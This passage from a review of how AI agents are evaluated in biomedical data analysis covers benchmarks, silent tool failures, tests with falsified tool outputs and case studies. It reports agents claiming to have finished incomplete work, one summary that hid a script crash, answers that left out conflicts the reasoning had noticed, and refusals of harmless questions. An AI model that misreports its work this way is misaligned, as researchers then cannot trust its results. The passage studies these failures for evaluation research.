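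Results for the same models on several benchmarks suggest that the tasks and scoring explain most of the difference.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompBioBench | Find one certain answer | Over 80% | – |
| BixBench | Answer questions about a real analysis | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| BixBench3 | Carry out a whole study with a given method | – | 43.1% |
| GeneBench-Pro | Choose the method and estimate a quantity | 8.9% | 12.0% |

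The claim by Nair and colleagues covers only problems with a narrow scope and a checkable answer, so it is compatible with the low scores elsewhere. The tasks also differ in length. Koch and colleagues report that models took 11 to 18 minutes on average for a CompBioBench task, compared with 6.8 hours for one of their own tasks. A whole study also contains several outputs, each of which must closely match a published table.

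Li and Ho describe a gap "between noticing and acting" that helps explain the low scores on GeneBench-Pro. Models often spot a warning sign in the data but ignore it in their analysis. In the colitis study, for example, an agent might report that the samples cluster by hospital and then compare cases with controls without adjusting for hospital. Stronger models differed from weaker ones mainly in acting on what they noticed.

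LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes 21 problems in which agents have to draw a scientific conclusion from single-cell data without being told which method to use. The best systems succeeded in 16 of 63 runs (25.4%).

### Whether errors compound

A common explanation for failures in long analyses is that a small chance of error at each step adds up. By the earlier formula for chains of reasoning, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a ten-step analysis without error only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time.

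In BixBench3, the pass rate was 0.30 for outputs at depth one, 0.44 at depth two and 0.24 at depth three. If every step had the same chance of success and each output depended on all the steps before it, a rate of 0.30 at depth one would imply 0.09 at depth two and about 0.03 at depth three.

One likely reason is that some steps are harder than others. Outputs at depth one come straight from the raw files, so they involve the heaviest computation. The studies also contribute different numbers of outputs at each depth, so comparing the averages partly means comparing different studies.

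An output can also fail the test and still be good enough for the next step. Suppose an agent counts both reads of each sequenced pair, while the published counts include each pair once. Its counts will be about twice the published ones, which lowers $\rho_c$ and may cause the table to fail. But the ratio between cases and controls will hardly change, so the comparison between them can still pass.

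The steps of an analysis probably don't succeed independently of each other either. If every step succeeded in half of all analyses, and each step in the other half succeeded 90% of the time, the average success rate per step would still be 95%. But 67% of ten-step analyses would succeed, instead of 60%.

Errors may still harm later steps. In BixBench3, outputs at depth three or more had the lowest pass rate. In OmicsBench, every combination of model and harness scored lower on subtasks that depended on earlier answers. Scores also fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first and second subtasks of a session. However, later subtasks may be harder in themselves. A better test would give some agents the correct intermediate result and let others continue from their own, but neither benchmark did this.

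An agent can have a high average score and still leave many analyses incomplete. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests agents on 97 scientific workflows, ten of them in the life sciences, and counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every requirement. The highest average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no system completed more than 20.6% of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements and an agent met each one independently 88% of the time, it would meet all ten only 28% of the time.

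An agent's claim that it has finished a task is weak evidence that the task is complete, so users may not learn that something is missing. In *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of the unsuccessful runs in Claude Code, a widely used harness, ended with the agent claiming that it had finished.

### What grading the process adds

A final answer can be right for the wrong reasons, as in the kidney calculation where two mistakes cancelled out. It can also differ from the published answer because of one debatable setting in an otherwise sound analysis. Process grading examines the data, code, settings and intermediate results as well as the final answer. BiomniBench, which Biomni's makers and other researchers published in May 2026, grades biomedical agents this way.

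Two agents could report the same list of genes in the colitis study even if one matched the samples to their labels by name and the other matched them by position, which worked only because both files had the same order. A grader that reads only the list would give them equal marks, but one that reads the code could see that the second agent's method would fail if the files were in different orders.

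In *FrontierChallenge*, language models read 1,164 records of agents' work and rated the process, including whether claims matched what the agent had observed and whether it corrected its errors. The models did not see the reference outputs. Their ratings correlated strongly with the final scores, so process ratings seem to measure something relevant to success. But they do not replace a check of the output, since Claude Opus 5 had the highest process rating, 3.77 out of 4, and completed only 17.5% of the tasks. Opus 5 also served as arbiter on the panel of judges, and models sometimes favour their own work.

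Process grades are most useful for showing where an analysis went wrong. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, acribbs argues that a system that quietly does the wrong thing can have a similar average score to one that reliably does the right thing. The post describes FlowBench, which runs each test three times and scores three tiers of work separately. It also cites an Anthropic case study in which models retrieved the same viral dataset three different ways on three identical runs.

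Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, reviewed 109 systems and 28 benchmarks or other evaluation resources. They found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than the records needed to repeat an analysis and trace its claims. They also warned that software can correctly execute a workflow that is unsuitable for the question. Even with a complete log, someone therefore still has to judge whether the method makes sense. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests the process more directly by altering the inputs to see how agents respond.

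### When the reference standard is wrong or too narrow

BixBench3 and OmicsBench treat published results as correct, but papers contain errors. An agent would lose points for correctly labelling a sample that the original researchers mislabelled. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a paper may describe its methods incorrectly or incompletely, which leaves the agent to guess a setting that the original team chose.

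An agent can also lose points for using a valid alternative method. For example, two accepted programs for finding active regions of DNA may draw the boundaries differently, and both may be valid. BixBench3 addresses this by prescribing the method, which makes the scoring fairer but means that a high score does not show whether an agent can choose a suitable analysis.

GeneBench-Pro uses simulated data instead, so its makers know the true answer. They check that reasonable choices lead to an accepted result and that plausible mistakes do not. However, simulated data can't test for the unanticipated problems that real data can contain. OpenAI created the benchmark and reports the highest scores for its own models, although it gave 50 problems to an outside company, Artificial Analysis, for independent testing.

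Formatting errors can lower a model's score as much as scientific errors. In one BixBench3 task, Claude Opus 5 replaced the required column names with its own labels, so the grading program treated the columns as missing. Similar errors affected two other tasks. Opus 5 ranked seventh overall with a score of 0.41, but when Koch and colleagues excluded those three tasks for every model, it ranked second with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458. A person could correct a column name in seconds, but in an automated workflow the same error could stop the next program or make it read the wrong column.

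A low score may also reflect refusals. Vals AI runs BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's set of questions about biological data, and gives zero for refusals and technical failures as well as for wrong answers. A model whose safety filter blocks a harmless biology question would therefore lose points without making an analytical mistake.

Some measurement errors could make agents look better than they are. Several of the papers behind BixBench3 date from 2021 to 2024, so models may have seen their findings during training. A model is unlikely to recall a table of thousands of numbers, but knowing a paper's main result could help an agent choose between two analyses. BixBench3 blocks access to the papers during a run, but this does not remove what a model has already learned. OmicsBench keeps 94 of its 97 tasks private, but the papers behind them are public. Genentech warns that people have posted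 CompBioBench solutions online and asks users to make sure their agents do not find them.

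## Audits and tests with faulty tools

Researchers who deliberately look for failures find that agents often pass on incomplete or false tool results without a warning. An audit of 15 biological and medical resources confirmed 91 such failures, most of which arose before the result reached the agent. In experiments with altered tool results, agents repeated the false information in roughly a third to two thirds of cases. Agents seem more likely to report a problem when it comes with an error message, such as a refused connection.

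### Silent failures in ToolUniverse

ToolUniverse is a collection of scientific tools that agents can call, and TxAgent gets its drug data through it. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) used ToolUniverse to search for silent failures. They counted a failure as silent if the call appeared to succeed, the result was not good enough for the task, and nothing alerted the agent or the user.

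Most databases have a website for people and an application programming interface (API) for programs. The wrapper sits between the API and the agent, so information can be lost in either the API or the wrapper. For each resource, a language model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to differ. It then turned each suspected difference into a test question with real identifiers, such as a request for the disorder score at every position of one protein. The questions did not ask the agent to check whether its results were complete, because the aim was to see what it did unprompted.

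An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, answered the questions, and another model judged the answers. The team ran four more questions about a suspected failure if it appeared in the first run, and two more if it didn't. This automated stage covered 63 resources. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 of these resources by hand. They looked up the information on the resource's website and repeated the calls, both directly through the API and through the agent. They confirmed 91 failures.

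| Where the failure arose | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | AMPSphere's website predicts whether a peptide damages red blood cells, but its API omits the prediction |
| Wrapper | 25 | The API of BV-BRC, a database of microbes, returns quality scores for genomes, but the wrapper drops them |
| The resource itself, or the agent's reading of the result | 11 | The agent took a significance score from ChIP-Atlas for a raw count |
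| Unclear | 3 | – |

The ChIP-Atlas score is $-10\log_{10} q$, where $q$ is a p-value corrected for multiple testing. A score of 500 therefore means $q = 10^{-50}$, which is very strong evidence that a protein binds at that place on the DNA. An agent that mistakes 500 for a count could compare it with other counts and draw a meaningless conclusion.

A better model might avoid that mistake, but it could not restore a field that the wrapper has removed. ClinVar, for example, collects laboratories' reports on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Its website marks which reports count towards the overall classification, but the wrapper omits these marks. An agent asked how strong the evidence is could therefore include reports that ClinVar disregards. A better model could at best report that information might be missing, or look for it elsewhere.

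The division between API and wrapper failures is approximate. Singh and colleagues classify one failure involving a database of microscope images as the agent's misinterpretation, but they describe its cause as a field the wrapper omitted. They also attribute a limit on search results to the wrapper in one place and to the API in another. Either way, these failures arose before the agent read the result.

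### From a cut-off search to a false claim

A ToolUniverse search of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 entries on the three-dimensional structure of proteins, viruses and other biological material. Singh and colleagues use this case to illustrate how results cut short by a database limit can end up being presented as complete.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent what share of EMDB's ribosome entries are sharp enough to show individual atoms. The search matches 4,000 entries, but the API returns only the first 1,000 and reports success, and the wrapper passes them on. The agent counts 450 sharp entries among them and writes that 45% of EMDB's ribosome entries show individual atoms. That figure is correct for the 1,000 entries it received. But if the API lists the newest entries first, and newer microscopes produce sharper images, the share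 among all 4,000 is lower.

The database's limit on the number of entries it returns is a harmless way to keep replies short. It leads to an error when the agent describes "the first 1,000 entries returned" as "the ribosome entries in EMDB". The best clue is the round number of records, which a reader would see only in the log or if the agent reported it. Asking the database how many entries match would show whether any are missing.

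### Why the counts are not failure rates

The team wrote each test because something in the documentation suggested a problem, so the silent failure rate of 46% (91 of 198) can't be assumed to hold for ordinary database queries. An everyday request for a protein's name or length might not involve the missing fields.

The choice of resources may also have raised the figure. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that they chose the 15 resources because these had documented candidate failures, and in another that they chose them at random. Results for individual resources are based on few tests. For example, Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, had nine failures in 12 tests. Because developers keep changing APIs and wrappers, some of the 91 failures may no longer occur.

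On the other hand, the model that proposed the tests probably missed failures that left no trace in the documentation. Most tests also involved a single resource, whereas a real analysis may pass results through several. So the audit is good evidence that silent failures exist in widely used resources and of the forms they take, but it can't be used to predict how often a researcher will encounter one.

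### When a tool returns something false

The failures in ToolUniverse were mostly omissions. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what agents do when a tool returns false information. They gave 14 models three tasks, each with its own tool, and altered the results before the model saw them:

- For 418 factual questions, the agent could search the web. The team replaced the right answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one. A search for Germany's chancellor, for example, named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.
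- For summaries of papers and novels, the agent relied on a sub-agent, a second model that reads a document and reports back. The team replaced one main claim in its report with a false one.
- For 300 arithmetic problems, the agent could run code. The team made every number in the output wrong by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate measures how often the false information ends up in the final answer:

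$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{runs whose final answer uses the false information}}{\text{runs in which a tool returned it}}.$$

Adopting a tool's result is not always a mistake, because a model that has never seen a paper has little basis for rejecting the sub-agent's summary of it. The override rate is therefore more informative. It is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages for the 14 models, in percent.

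| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems on its own. When the code executor returned wrong numbers, the model repeated them on 49.1% of the problems it could otherwise solve. Across models, this rate ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

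The override rate was above one half both for facts that change often, where a model might reasonably trust a search over its own memory, and for facts that never change. Several models named the monkey Albert II as the first animal to orbit the Earth after reading altered search results, although all 14 had correctly named the dog Laika without them.

The models sometimes accepted even absurd tool results. When the search results gave the number 11 as Germany's chancellor, or contained a similar substitution, the models repeated the error 12.6% of the time. They repeated invented names and implausible numbers or dates 36.9% of the time. When the code executor's output was wrong by a factor of 2 to about 100, they used it in 24.5% of cases.

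Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, but the problem also affects larger ones. Yang and colleagues gave part of the search test to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%, though newer models may do better.

None of these tasks was biomedical, so the rates may not apply to drug doses or gene functions. The team also altered the results on purpose, so the rates describe what happens after a tool fails, not how often tools fail. The omissions in ToolUniverse may be even harder for a model to notice than false values, because a missing record doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

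### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt on six of the models. The first was to compare the tool's results with the model's own knowledge and the task's requirements, the second was to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and the third was to report any conflict to the user. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of correct answers when the tool worked properly, and adoption is the adoption rate when the tool returned false information.

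| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search: adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code: adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false answers most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject some correct results. With search, it lowered adoption of false answers by 7.8 points and accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points. If avoiding a false answer matters as much as keeping a right one, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 30% of search results are false ($3.3/(3.3+7.8) \approx 0.30$), and few people would use a search tool with that error rate.

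The instruction to verify is the safer choice, because it lowered adoption of false results by 4 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Models given this instruction still adopted 70% of the false search answers. The test design may have limited how much verification could help. The team assigned each question one false answer, so further searches probably returned it again, and rerunning a program produced altered numbers again. In real use, a second source would often be independent of the first.

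Labels on search results had a smaller effect. When models were instructed to consider the label, mean adoption was 70.3% for false results labeled "Low" reliability and 74.9% for those labeled "High". All six models had lower adoption under "Low", but the 4.6-point difference is modest for such a direct warning. The provider must also know which results are doubtful in order to label them, and in the ToolUniverse audit nobody had flagged the missing fields.

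Additional training did not solve the problem either. Of the main training methods, the one that reduced adoption the most lowered it by 4.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the results were sound.

### Failed calls in a drug-reasoning competition

CURE-Bench, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, tested AI systems on questions about drug treatment. *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (Demirhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports one team's later audit of its own logs, covering 2,079 test questions. The team counted 342,515 failures in which a tool call lacked a required parameter, which might be a drug's name, and these made up more than 99% of all failures.

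That is about 165 failures per question, so the software probably kept repeating calls that could not succeed. Other systems have a milder form of this problem. *MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) reports that TxAgent repeated calls because it had formatted the parameter names incorrectly.

The failed calls may help explain why the tools contributed so little. *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 67.1% without tools and 69.6% with them, a small gain compared with those from working calculators and databases in other experiments. Stronger competitors may have had fewer failures. Xie and Zhang's *CureAgent* (2025) took second place with 83.8% on a later set of questions.

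A call with a missing parameter normally produces an error message, so these failures were easy to count in the logs. But anyone who saw only the answers may not have noticed them, because an answer of "B" looks the same whether the agent found evidence for it or guessed after 165 failed calls.

### Why 154 changed letters may not mean 154 changed answers

Demirhan and colleagues also found that some questions appeared more than once, and that 154 of 155 repeats received a different answer letter. They call this extreme instability, which is correct if the options came in the same order each time. If the order changed, an agent could choose the same drug twice and give two different letters.

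In their abstract, Demirhan and colleagues describe the repeats as duplicated "stems", meaning the text of the question without its options, and do not specify the order of the options. Neither random guessing nor random shuffling of the options would plausibly change the letter in 154 of 155 repeats, which suggests that something other than instability was involved. An agent that picked one of four letters at random each time would give a different letter in about three quarters of the repeats, or 116. An agent that always chose the same drug from randomly shuffled options would also change letters about 116 times.

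A systematic change in the options would explain this result better. In their own experiments, Cofala and colleagues moved every option to a new position. If the options were rearranged that way here, an agent that always chose the same answer would change its letter in all 155 repeats. Alternatively, the repeats may have shared a stem such as "Which drug is safest for this patient?" but offered different drugs.

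Cofala and colleagues found that rearranging the options generally lowered accuracy, so order can also affect the answer itself. But the figure of 154 should not count as evidence of instability until someone compares the text of the chosen options instead of their letters.

### Corrupted and misleading files

The ten tasks in *BioAgent Bench* are common analyses, such as finding the mutation behind a family's cystic fibrosis or comparing gene activity in a fungus under two conditions. With intact files, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%.

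These scores measure completion more than correctness, because the grading model was instructed to prioritize completing the pipeline. When GPT-5.2 repeated tasks four times, its results often differed. On average, two runs of the same task shared 43% of the items, such as genes or pathways, that appeared in either result.

The researchers then damaged the input files and read the logs to see how the agent reacted. It noticed the damage in seven of the ten tasks. In six of these, they had replaced about 90% of the letters in the DNA or RNA sequences with N, which stands for an unknown base. In the seventh, they had changed every count in a single-cell dataset to 777.

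The agent often continued the analysis after noticing the damage. In three tasks it flagged the problem and tried to work around it, for example by running a different analysis or downloading reference data. In another it continued until a later program failed. With the single-cell data, it identified the problem and stopped, as the researchers wanted.

The agent missed the damage in the other three tasks. In one, a table of gene statistics contained constant, uninformative values. In another, four bacterial genomes had 1,600 extra letters inserted at random. In the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers scrambled the sheet describing the family members so that it contradicted the prompt, but the agent used it anyway and reported a wrong result. The scrambled sheet resembled the mismatched labels in the colitis example.

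Misleading extra files caused errors in two of the ten tasks. In one, the agent was supposed to compare four genomes of the bacterium *Micrococcus*, but it loaded every file with a particular ending and so included an *E. coli* genome. In the other, it searched a virus database when the task was to identify bacteria.

Irrelevant text in the prompt reduced completion more. When the researchers added between about 800 and 1,900 words of background, completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. It fell by 100 points in three tasks, where the agent kept restating the instructions and then gave up, but rose by 75 points in another. The researchers ran each altered task only once, so chance may account for much of this variation. Current models may cope better than GPT-5.2.

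### Which failures reach the user

Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally told the user when a database was unavailable or refused access, at least in tests with a single tool. It often failed to mention that results might be cut off. They did not count how often each happened, but the difference makes sense because a refused connection returns an error message that the model reads before answering, while missing records produce no message.

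However, an agent's reasoning can also mention a problem that its final answer leaves out. In runs with search or code where a model had adopted false information, Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of final answers. Without Muse Glimmer, which wrote many of the warnings, the share was 1.5%. When two Qwen models used false numbers from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 64% to 73%. Reading the reasoning would therefore often have revealed an error that the final answer gave no reason to suspect.

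Similar failures occur in other sciences. *Plausible but Wrong*, a study of agents in astrophysics, found that in stress tests a system often produced physically inconsistent results without detecting the problem.

Empty replies are especially easy to misread. In the ToolUniverse audit, the agent had to find clinical trials that had violated FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting results. The correct search term for the registry was "FDAAA 801", but the agent added the word "violations" and got nothing back. A user could take this to mean that no trial had broken the law.

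## Case studies of agents on real research questions

Agents have produced several biomedical findings that held up when experts repeated the analysis or tested the findings on cells. But when researchers had one agent repeat a published eye-disease analysis 18 times, most runs contained an error that was not apparent from the results, and many had the same error. Case studies like these can show that an agent is able to answer a real research question, but they are poor evidence of how often it will, because developers choose which attempts to publish.

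### A published eye study, repeated by an agent

In wet age-related macular degeneration (AMD), abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina, and doctors inject drugs into the eye to limit the damage. A 2021 study used 12 years of records on 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The study measured how long eyes took to reach a score of 70 letters on a standard eye chart, how long they stayed at that level, and how long they took to fall to 35 letters or fewer.

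The data and the R code are public, which gave Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, a reference standard. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data but not the paper or the code, with one of three levels of instruction:

- Data only. The agent had to propose two research questions.
- Aims. The agent received definitions of the three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out.
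- Written plan. The agent received a plan that the researchers had drafted from the original paper's methods, and carried it out.

The team used Claude in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes files and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including to choose the programming language. The team ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total.

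The nine data-only runs produced 18 questions. Two reviewers with experience in eye research gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. Six of the 18 were about whether patients had completed their initial course of injections. Cowork's questions were more varied, but some needed information that the dataset lacked. One about ethnic disparities, for example, required data on patients' social and economic circumstances.

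Of the other 18 runs, 17 finished. Their estimated median times were nearly identical (e.g. 2.03 or 2.04 years to reach 70 letters). The table shows two other results for that outcome. The hazard ratio compares eyes whose vision differs by five letters at the start of treatment. The original value of 1.434 means that, at any given time, the eye with better starting vision reaches 70 letters at a rate about 43% higher.

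| Instruction and mode | Eyes analysed (original: 5,978) | Hazard ratio per five letters (original: 1.434) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims, Chat | 5,794 in all three runs | 1.44 in two runs after conversion; the third run's script crashed |
| Aims, Code | 5,794 in all three runs | 1.44 in all three runs after conversion |
| Aims, Cowork | 5,978 in two runs, 5,794 in one | 1.427, 1.329, 1.427 |
| Written plan, Chat | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.260, 1.219, 1.430 |
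| Written plan, Code | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.264, 1.436, 1.430 |
| Written plan, Cowork | 5,978 in one run, 5,809 in another; the third failed | 1.433, 1.261 |

### The 184 missing eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that received only the aims left out 184 eyes, as did one Cowork run, because the code used a strict inequality where the original analysis used a non-strict one. For example, filtering for values above zero instead of zero or more drops every case recorded as exactly zero, and the code runs without a warning either way.

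The loss was 3% of the eyes and barely changed the median times or the hazard ratio, so a reader could not have detected it from those figures. In another study, the cases on the boundary might differ more from the rest and affect the result.

Explicit rules about which eyes to include mostly prevented errors in the number of eyes analyzed. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with a written plan included the right number, although their table lists 5,809 eyes for one Cowork run.

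The model could have detected the discrepancy, because it gave the correct figure of 5,978 eyes when the researchers asked about the published study in separate sessions without any files. The runs that found 5,794 eyes reported that number without comment. This is good evidence that the agent was analysing the data instead of reciting the paper, but it also means that the agent did not check its count against the published figure.

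### A correct result on an unusual scale

Five of the runs that received only the aims reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks very different from 1.434. They had calculated it for each single letter of starting vision, while the original study used steps of five letters. In this kind of model (a Cox model), each extra letter multiplies the rate by the same factor, so five letters multiply it five times:

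$$1.075^5 = 1.075 \times 1.075 \times 1.075 \times 1.075 \times 1.075 \approx 1.436.$$

The two results therefore agree. Multiplying the 7.5% increase by five would give 37.5%, which is too low because the increases compound. A doctor who overlooked the units might conclude that starting vision hardly matters.

### A variable the plan had excluded

In their written plan, the researchers told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why. An eye receives more injections the longer it is treated, so the count depends on the time that the model is meant to explain. The researchers also described how to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals. According to Wu and colleagues, every run that divided follow-up this way still included the injection count in the model.

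The error affected some runs more than others. Four of the eight completed runs still had hazard ratios close to the original, between 1.430 and 1.436. The other four had ratios between 1.219 and 1.264, though one of these runs also contained a second error. At 1.219, better starting vision raises the rate by 22% instead of 43%, which is about half the apparent effect.

The second error occurred in a Cowork run that used Python instead of R. The run divided the follow-up too finely and produced 83,088 rows of data, where the original had 35,949. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach 70 letters first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The faulty run's concordance was 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the original, so its model appeared to be better. The clearest clue to the error was the number of rows in the log.

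In the same run, the agent also reversed a result for the second outcome. It reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical and offered an explanation. A clinician would probably have doubted the direction of the effect, but finding the cause of the reversal required reading the code.

### Good plans with faulty code

All nine plans that the agent wrote for itself named suitable statistical methods and the main variables, but the best plans led to some of the worst analyses. The most precise plan, from a Chat run, specified that starting vision should enter the model in steps of five letters, but the script entered it as a set of categories and crashed. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, excluded the injection count, but the code included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The vaguest plan came from another Cowork run,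 which analysed the right number of eyes and came within 0.5% of the original hazard ratio.

Wu and colleagues suggest that writing a plan and writing code are separate processes in a language model, though they mention other explanations, such as limits on how much text a model can take in. Because there were only nine plans, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

Errors can arise when a plan leaves open a detail that the code has to settle, such as whether "above" includes the boundary. An instruction to leave a variable out is also harder to verify than an instruction to add one, because nothing in the finished code marks where the variable should be absent. In either case, approving the plan does not check the analysis, so a reviewer has to compare the plan with the model formula and the filters in the code.

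The written summaries were more dependable than the code, in that they usually copied its numbers correctly. Reviewers rated eight of the 17 longer narrative summaries satisfactory on every criterion and found only minor problems in seven more. One of the two worst came from the run with the reversed result. The other claimed that the drug aflibercept helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner, although the original study found no difference between drugs. The summary for the crashed Chat script described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

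The data-to-paper system, which Ifargan and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* in 2025, had already shown that a language model could go from a dataset to a manuscript, and Wu and colleagues cite it as a proof of concept. But a finished manuscript is weak evidence of a sound analysis, since nearly all the faulty runs here also produced one.

### Why repeating the analysis did not help

Repeating an analysis, like taking a vote over several chains of reasoning, exposes only mistakes that vary from run to run. A researcher who ran the Code version three times with only the aims would have got 5,794 eyes each time and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Across all nine runs with the aims, seven gave 5,794 and two gave the correct number, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

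The plans had the same weakness. The three that Code wrote were almost identical and vague about the same two details, the scale for vision and how to handle injections. Code was the most reproducible mode in the study, but that is an advantage only when the analysis is right.

Comparing runs across modes revealed more than repeating them in one mode. Two of the Cowork runs produced 5,978, so someone who compared them with the Code runs would have had reason to check the filters. This check is still unreliable, because Chat and Code made the same error and all three modes ran on the same model. An independent count of eligible eyes, by a person or an existing program, would have been a stronger test.

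### Flaws in the original analysis

The original study is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues tested its Cox models and found that several important variables violated the basic assumption that a variable has the same effect throughout follow-up. If good starting vision helps more in the first year than in the fifth, a single hazard ratio of 1.434 combines the two effects and may describe neither well.

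The original code also treated every eye as independent, although some belonged to the same patient. A patient's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than eyes from two different patients. Ignoring this usually makes the results look more certain than they are.

The agent repeated both flaws. Only one of its runs mentioned the assumption that effects stay constant over time, and none tested it. Its result therefore matched the published number partly because it made the same mistakes. A better analysis, such as one that let the effect of baseline vision change over time, would have counted as an error, as it would in benchmarks that treat published results as correct.

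When the team later told the agent to run diagnostic tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. In two of those runs, it also fixed the violated assumption without being told to. The agent evidently had the technical skill, so adding these tests to the written plan would be a simple precaution.

These findings come from one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Messier hospital records would probably cause more problems, while newer models may avoid some of these errors.

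### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, looks for new findings in a dataset, which is a broader task than repeating a known analysis. A scientist supplies the data and an objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours. It runs many data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel, which share findings through a common record. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, according to Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*.

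To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Scientists tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% accurate overall. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
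| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Interpretations were the least accurate claims, and they are usually what a reader most wants from a report. Only 19 were checked, so the true share that are accurate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and their evaluators also noticed that it made excessively strong claims. A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each. If the overall error rate applies, about 15 to 20 claims in each report are wrong, and the reader does not know which ones.

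The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries. Three repeat results from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during the run, and the developers describe the other four as new contributions. In one of the repeats, Kosmos analysed brain chemicals from cooled mice and identified the same main pathway as the original researchers. It also ruled out an alternative explanation, but the data could not support that conclusion because they recorded the amounts of the chemicals at one moment, not how fast the brain was making them.

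In another case, on scarring of the heart muscle, people specified the statistical packages as well as the data. The method compares people with inherited genetic variants that raise or lower levels of a protein, to see whether the protein is likely to affect the disease. Kosmos and a human analyst each found 32 such proteins, with 31 in common, and both ranked an antioxidant protein called SOD2 first. Higher levels of SOD2 seemed to protect against scarring.

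The agreement is impressive, but the run had problems. The step meant to check whether the same genetic variant influences both the protein and the scarring failed because of badly stored p-values, clashing column names and missing information. Kosmos switched to a different method instead of repairing the step. This did no harm in this case, since the human analysis later supported the conclusion. Kosmos also proposed that a particular variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory RNA binds to the SOD2 messenger RNA, but current databases list no predicted site there. Laboratory tests of the system's predictions were still under way when the paper was published.

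In a diabetes case, Kosmos searched several databases for signs that any of 12 regulatory proteins controlled a group of five genes. It built its explanation around the one significant result, which had a p-value of 0.042. If there were 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$. Unless the reported p-value already corrects for the number of tests, it is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Other data link one of the five genes, *SSR1*, to diabetes, which supports part of the explanation but not the regulatory protein's role.

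In a study of ageing brain cells, Kosmos proposed that certain vulnerable neurons lose proteins that keep a signal for removal hidden inside the cell, and that the brain's immune cells then destroy those neurons. When the team looked for the same pattern in independent data, a second mouse dataset showed the same changes in gene activity, though smaller ones, and human data showed a comparable trend. Neither dataset establishes that losing the proteins causes the neurons to die. Testing that would require an experiment that restores or removes the proteins.

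### Robin

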